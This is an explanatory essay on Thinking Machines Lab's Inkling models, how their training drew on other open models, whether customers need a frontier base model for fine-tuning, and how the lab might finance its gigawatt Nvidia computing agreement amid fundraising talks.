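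This step used little computing, but it could still have influenced the model a lot. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the model already does well some of the time, so a few good examples at the start can determine which methods it goes on to develop.

Inkling and Kimi K2.5 have similar scores on several reasoning tests. Inkling scored 29.7 percent on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, to Kimi's 29.4, and 87.2 percent on GPQA Diamond, a science test, to Kimi's 87.9. Inkling was well ahead on agentic tasks, with 63.8 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 to Kimi's 51.3 and a GDPval-AA rating of 1238 to Kimi's 1009. Training Inkling to imitate Kimi can't be the whole explanation for its results, because imitation alone wouldn't normally produce a lead that large. The close reasoning scores may be a coincidence. To find out how much Kimi's data contributed, the lab would have to train a version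 without it, and it has published no such comparison.

Other models may have contributed more than the lab's announcement mentions. In the model card, Thinking Machines Lab lists synthetic data among its training sources but doesn't name the models that generated it. The lab based Inkling 2 Small's image component on Perception Encoder, a published design, whereas it had trained Inkling's image and audio components from scratch.

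Inkling shows that the lab can pre-train a very large model and run reinforcement learning on it at scale. It is weaker evidence that the lab could have reached the same level of capability without other developers' open models.

### Whether a base model has to be at the frontier

A customer doesn't need the best general model if training can make a weaker one better at the customer's own task. Bridgewater's results are the best evidence for this, since its Qwen model performed far worse than the best prompted frontier model before training and better afterward. The newsletter mtslive, in *Thinky's Twinky Inkling*, called Inkling's benchmarks "waifish" but the direction promising, and partly credited the lab's paper with Bridgewater for the current popularity of open models.

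The strongest closed models are also not really alternatives for a customer who wants to control training or keep the weights. Inkling 2 Small looks much better when compared only with models that customer can retrain. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 15 points ahead on the index, but training it on Tinker costs 21 times as much per token. The cheaper model may well be good enough for sorting claims into leaks and seepage.

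There is also a good case that the base should be as strong as possible. Since reinforcement learning needs answers with different scores, it can't teach a model much about a task the model never solves. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task and writes eight answers, the chance that they include both successes and failures is

1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸.

At a success rate of 1 percent, only 8 percent of tasks would produce a useful mix, compared with 57 percent at a success rate of 10 percent. A stronger base model can therefore learn from many more of the customer's examples, and can attempt work that a weaker one would never get right.

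In the lab's own tests, Inkling 2 Small learned an investment-analysis task faster than Inkling-Small, the weaker base model, and also reached a higher final score, 智东西 reported. The training data came from public earnings calls.

Strong base models also help with cases the training data leaves out. Cognition's small bug-finding model, for example, was much weaker on unfamiliar cases. A lack of general ability would probably be a bigger problem for a customer whose work changes often than for one whose cases are mostly similar.

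How strong the base model has to be depends on the task. Bridgewater's tasks had short answers, thousands of expert labels and a clear standard of success, and the insurer's claims are similar. An agent that investigates a disputed claim for hours has to plan, use tools and recover from mistakes, and a model is unlikely to learn all those skills from a few thousand examples. For that kind of work, Inkling 2 Small is at a serious disadvantage to frontier models.

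The lab says customers should choose a base model partly by benchmarks and partly by trying it out. To show that Inkling can be customized, the lab had it write and run a training job that taught it to avoid the letter "e", which took about 27 minutes. The demonstration shows that Inkling can operate Tinker, but a program can check that task perfectly, unlike an adjuster's judgment.

A better measure would be to train several base models on the same data with the same training budget, then test them on new cases. The lab has done this for a few tasks it chose itself. An insurer can do it with its own claims. At November prices, one supervised pass on each of Qwen3.5-9B, Inkling-Small and Inkling 2 Small would cost the insurer $282 in total, not counting any tuning of the learning rate.

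## What the Nvidia agreement showed about the lab's plans

In March 2026, four months before it released a model of its own, the lab announced that it would train frontier models on at least a gigawatt of Nvidia computers. A firm order for tens of billions of dollars' worth of equipment would be much stronger evidence of the lab's plans than a target that either company could let lapse. The companies haven't published the contract, so outsiders have to infer the lab's plans from the amount of computing, the investment, the date, and what has happened since.

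### The lab in March 2026

The lab had raised about $2 billion. According to Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025), the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, which valued the lab at $10 billion before the new money, or $12 billion after it. Sacra's *Thinking Machines*, a profile of the company for investors, lists Nvidia, Cisco, the trading firm Jane Street and the government of Albania among the other backers. AMD also invested through its venture arm, and The Next Web's *NVIDIA makes ‘significant investment’ in Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) called this somewhat unusual for Nvidia's main rival in chips.

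In November 2025 the lab was trying to raise up to $5 billion for research, hiring and computing, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars*. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Thinking Machines Aims to Quadruple Valuation to $60 Billion* cited a Bloomberg report that the valuation under discussion was between $50 billion and $60 billion. By March the lab had not announced a round at a valuation in that range.

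Thinking Machines Lab had grown from about 30 employees to about 120 in a year, but it had lost three of its cofounders. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in 2025. In January 2026, Murati said the lab had parted ways with Barret Zoph, its chief technology officer. Less than an hour later, OpenAI said that Zoph and Luke Metz, another cofounder, were returning. A source close to the lab told Axios that it had hired more people from top AI labs than it had lost to rivals. That is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison gives losing a cofounder the same weight as gaining any new employee.

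Tinker was the lab's only product, and at that point every model on it came from another developer. A gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems would contain roughly 196,000 GPUs, or about 1,600 per employee at the lab.

### The case that the lab was becoming a frontier developer

Axios took the deal as a sign that Murati meant to compete at frontier scale, "not just build tools on top of others' models". Its reasoning was that only the largest AI labs had approached a gigawatt.

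The amount of computing is the best argument for this. Tinker would need an enormous number of customers to use a gigawatt, but pre-training very large models could use that much. The site that Nvidia is helping to build for Japan's national AI infrastructure, which James described, is only a seventh as large.

The plan also fits the lab's earlier statements. In its founding statement, the lab wrote about building frontier models. Built In reported in January that Schulman, the lab's chief scientist, had said on a podcast that it would release its own models in 2026. The lab's intention to build models was therefore already public, but the agreement revealed how much computing it wanted for them, and when.

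Nvidia sells to nearly every large AI developer and can compare the lab with its competitors better than most investors can. eWeek's *Mira Murati’s Startup Lands Huge Nvidia Chip Deal* (2026) described the deal as a sign that the lab was still a serious contender after its departures, because in 2026 "Compute is credibility". The Next Web noted that Murati had turned down Meta's offer to buy the company in 2025, which makes more sense if she wanted to build something large and independent.

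All of this is good evidence of what the lab wanted. Whether it could pay for it is a separate matter.

### What a gigawatt costs

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has put the cost of a gigawatt of AI data-center capacity at up to $50 billion, according to The Next Web. The outlet also cites a Financial Times report that the chip supply alone was worth tens of billions. The lab's $2 billion would cover 4 percent of Huang's maximum, even if the lab had spent nothing on salaries or computing.

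The lab could not easily fill the gap by selling shares. At a valuation of $40 billion before the investment, raising $50 billion would mean selling 56 percent of the company ($50 billion of $90 billion).

The lab doesn't have to pay for everything at the start, though. Suppose another company builds the site and recovers its cost from the lab in equal yearly payments. The payment is

*C* × *i* / (1 − (1 + *i*)<sup>−*n*</sup>),

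where *C* is the cost, *i* the interest rate and *n* the number of years. With $50 billion, 8 percent and five years, that comes to $12.5 billion a year. This is a rough figure. Buildings last longer than five years, which would lower it, and electricity and staff would raise it.

Tinker is unlikely to bring in that much. The home insurer's supervised training pass on Inkling 2 Small costs $90, so the lab would have to sell 139 million jobs of that size every year to cover the payments, before its other costs. It would need a far larger business, probably running customers' models as well as training them, or investors willing to accept losses for years.

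A smaller first stage seems much more feasible. A tenth of a gigawatt would cost about $1.25 billion a year on the same terms and would power around 270 Vera Rubin racks. That is four times as many racks as it would take to repeat Inkling's pre-training in a month on the older GB300 hardware. With $5 billion, the lab could pay for a site of that size for four years. A reasonable skeptic would therefore conclude that the lab may well get a useful amount of Vera Rubin computing but can't yet pay for the headline amount.

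### How other companies pay for computing

Several AI companies have found ways to use large data centers without buying them. *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the investment firms Macquarie and GIC fund and own new American sites and Anthropic pays rent. *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the cloud company Lambda borrowed about $1 billion to buy Nvidia chips that Microsoft will lease.

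These arrangements suit tenants that lenders trust, because lenders get their money back only if the tenant keeps paying. Microsoft is among the safest tenants. If the tenant were a lab less than two years old with one source of revenue, a lender might want a higher interest rate, a large deposit, or a richer company's promise to pay if the lab can't.

Nvidia has made this kind of promise for OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) reports that OpenAI signed a ten-year lease on a site with 8 gigawatts of computing capacity, which SoftBank's SB Energy will build and own. Nvidia will be the only chip supplier and agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion, or about $13 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia has not announced any guarantee for Thinking Machines Lab, but one on a similar scale would do more to get a gigawatt built than the investments reported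 so far.

The amount a company invests can also fall far short of the figure in a joint announcement. Nvidia's deal with OpenAI is an example, although OpenAI is far larger than Thinking Machines. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI deployed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. OpenAI's February 2026 funding round included $30 billion from Nvidia. In early March, within a week of the Thinking Machines announcement, Huang said Nvidia would probably not invest the full $100 billion.

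A lab may not use its computers as it planned. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, describes how Elon Musk's xAI came to rent out huge amounts of GPU capacity to two competitors, Anthropic and Google. (A REIT is a company that owns property and collects rent.) Thinking Machines Lab could also rent out capacity it didn't need. This would make its commitment less risky, but it also means that a contract for a gigawatt doesn't prove that the lab will train anything that needs that much power.

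### What Nvidia's investment shows

An investor normally makes money only if the company does well, so an investment is a sign of confidence. Nvidia can also profit by selling hardware to Thinking Machines Lab, which makes its investment harder to interpret.

Suppose $30 billion of a $50 billion gigawatt goes to Nvidia, and that Nvidia keeps 70 percent of this, or $21 billion, after the cost of making the equipment. Suppose also that it invests $3 billion in the lab and the shares become worthless. Nvidia still breaks even if

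*p* × $21 billion = $3 billion,

where *p* is the chance that the investment leads to a gigawatt of sales that Nvidia wouldn't otherwise have made. The answer is about 14 percent. Nvidia could think the lab will probably fail to reach the full gigawatt and still find the investment worthwhile.

This calculation assumes that Nvidia needs the extra customer. If it can sell every rack it makes to somebody else, investing in the lab adds no sales, and the value of the shares becomes a much more important reason to invest. Computing power was in short supply in the spring of 2026. Alderson describes Anthropic tightening its customers' usage limits at peak hours because it didn't have enough. Nvidia may also have wanted more customers that, unlike Google and Amazon, don't design their own chips. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each motive counted.

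Critics call such deals "circular" because a supplier gives a customer money that the customer then spends on the supplier's products. This can make sales look like independent demand when the supplier is paying for some of them. If the customers later fail, the supplier loses both its investments and its sales. Axios expected the Ohio guarantee to revive fears of a circular AI bubble. Nvidia rejects the comparison with earlier bubbles. In a November 2025 memo to analysts, it said it does not rely on financing its customers to increase its revenue.

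The circular part of Thinking Machines Lab's purchase, funded by Nvidia's own investment, is probably small compared with the whole. In the example, Nvidia's $3 billion would cover a tenth of its $30 billion in sales, and the remaining $27 billion would have to come from elsewhere. The companies also have not said that the lab must spend the March investment on Nvidia hardware. A better objection than circularity is that Nvidia's money is far too little to solve the lab's financing problem, so its participation shouldn't persuade anyone that the problem is solved.

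SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that another young lab with a former OpenAI leader has access to the same systems. Because Nvidia backs several labs, its agreement with Thinking Machines Lab doesn't necessarily mean it believes in that lab in particular.

### The models that followed

The lab released Inkling four months after the agreement. This settled one part of Axios' prediction by showing that the lab would do more than build tools on other developers' models. But the lab trained Inkling on older hardware, so the release confirms that its stated intention was real but doesn't show that the agreement made the model possible.

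The claim about competing at frontier scale is still open. Inkling 2 Small scored half as high as GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and none of the lab's later models is as large as the first Inkling. *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the newest is small enough for a laptop. The name "Inkling 2 Small" suggests that a larger second-generation model may follow. The small releases are consistent with the lab saving its largest training run for the new hardware, but also with it being unable to afford a large run.

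### The search for more money

In September 2026, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that the lab was seeking to raise money again. It first put the amount at $1 billion or more, at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the investment, with existing investor Accel in talks to lead. It later changed the amount to between $5 billion and $6 billion, but many outlets had already repeated the lower figure, including PYMNTS in *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $1 Billion at $40 Billion Valuation*.

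The correction changes how long the lab could pay for the gigawatt. At $12.5 billion a year, $1 billion would cover about a month, while $5 billion to $6 billion would cover about five or six months, or several years of a smaller site.

Nvidia would provide roughly half the money, or $2.5 billion to $3 billion, in return for about 6 percent of the company, according to Dina (2026) in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*. Dina attributes the revised details to Andreessen Horowitz, which had described the talks to its own investors. A firm has good reason to be accurate with its investors, but it also benefits when one of its holdings looks valuable, and the lab itself had announced nothing.

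| Date | Amount | Valuation before the investment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | Completed |
| November 2025 | Up to $5 billion | $50 billion to $60 billion discussed | No deal announced |
| March 2026 | Undisclosed, from Nvidia | Undisclosed | Completed |
| September 2026 | $5 billion to $6 billion | At least $40 billion | In talks |
| November 2026 | $5 billion | $40 billion | In preparation |

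The valuation in the latest talks is four times that of the first round, but lower than the lab had hoped for a year earlier, before it had released a model. It is possible that investors liked the lab less after seeing Inkling. They may equally have worried about the departures, or the early figures may just have been an opening bid. (The reports from November 2025 don't make clear whether they include the new money, so the fall could be smaller than it looks.)

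Investors were still valuing new labs highly in October. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* that the lab, founded in late 2025, had raised $1 billion at four times its January value. Flapping Airplanes aims to train AI with less data and computing, so its investors are making a very different bet from those backing Thinking Machines Lab.

The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent on 5 November, according to The Next Web, and Reuters reported that investors were worried about how AI companies would finance their spending and what that spending would earn. The next day, Стаценко (2026) wrote in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* that the lab was preparing to raise $5 billion at a $40 billion valuation. DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*, an automatically generated news brief, gave the same figures and said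 the round started on 5 November.

Those terms probably came from talks held before the worst of the fall. Chip shares kept dropping through November, which would have given both lenders and shareholders reason to be more careful. Nobody appears to have reported that the round had closed by the start of December, and Sacra still listed the lab at $2 billion raised and a $12 billion valuation. A $5 billion round can take longer than a month to complete, so the lack of reports is little evidence of whether it will succeed.

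Statsenko also reported that a third of the team had left, some of them for Meta. A lab can replace people more easily than a gigawatt of computing capacity, but investors in a company with little revenue are largely paying for its researchers. More departures would make it harder to raise money for the computing, which is one reason researchers stay.

### No site yet, and an early-2027 target

The lab was supposed to start using Vera Rubin systems in early 2027. The systems themselves no longer look like the main obstacle. The cloud company CoreWeave was already validating Vera Rubin racks with Nvidia in June (Albertson, 2026, *Computing architecture redefined*), and Nvidia was selling them in volume by the autumn.

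The racks also need a building, cooling and large amounts of electricity. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, noted in August 2026 that nobody had publicly identified a site, a host or a power contract for the lab's gigawatt, and none appears to have become public since. A company can keep a lease private for a while, but a gigawatt site is hard to hide for long because it usually involves power companies, local permits and a lot of construction.

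FutureSearch's median estimate was that the lab would have 0.74 gigawatts of computing running by the end of 2028, including 0.1 to 0.2 from Google Cloud or smaller cloud companies. It gave a one-in-four chance of less than 0.39 gigawatts and a one-in-ten chance of less than 0.18. It expected deliveries under the Nvidia agreement to continue into 2029 or later, and named construction delays and a shortage of funds as the main risks. The median seems a little optimistic, since three months later the lab still had no announced site and had not finished its funding round.

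The lab was never likely to deploy a full gigawatt in early 2027, but it could still meet its target, because the companies promised only that "deployment" would begin around then. A few dozen racks in an existing data center would arguably count. Neither company appears to have changed the target, which was still on Thinking Machines Lab's website in November. If the lab announces that Vera Rubin systems are running, the number of racks will be better evidence of its plans than the date.

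The lab's publicly known contracts are much smaller. The Google Cloud agreement is reportedly worth single-digit billions of dollars. In September the lab signed a $65 million-a-year deal with the cloud company Crusoe, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe подписала соглашение с Thinking Machines Lab на $65 млн* (2026). Crusoe will run the Inkling models and two versions of GLM for the lab. At the rate calculated above, $65 million a year would pay for about 5 megawatts, or half a percent of a gigawatt. The comparison is loose because Crusoe is selling a managed service instead of bare computers, but it gives a sense of how much the lab's business would have to grow.

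### What the bill could mean for open models

Paying for a gigawatt could also make the lab less willing to give its models away. The lab doesn't aim to make money from Inkling, and Sacra points out that downloaded weights earn no hosting revenue by themselves. The lab can afford this while its training runs are fairly small, but if it owed billions of dollars a year for computing, it would be under pressure to charge for its best model. The simplest way to do that is to keep the weights closed and let customers fine-tune the model only on Tinker.

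The March announcement would allow the lab to keep a frontier model's weights closed. The companies said they would broaden access to "frontier AI and open models", which could easily be two different things. When Inkling came out, Axios warned that the lab's later models might not have open weights, and recalled that Murati was at OpenAI in 2019 when it held back the full version of GPT-2 over fears of misuse. The lab has since opened the weights of all four Inkling models. But they all cost far less than a frontier model trained on Vera Rubin would, and the lab has not promised to publish that model's weights.
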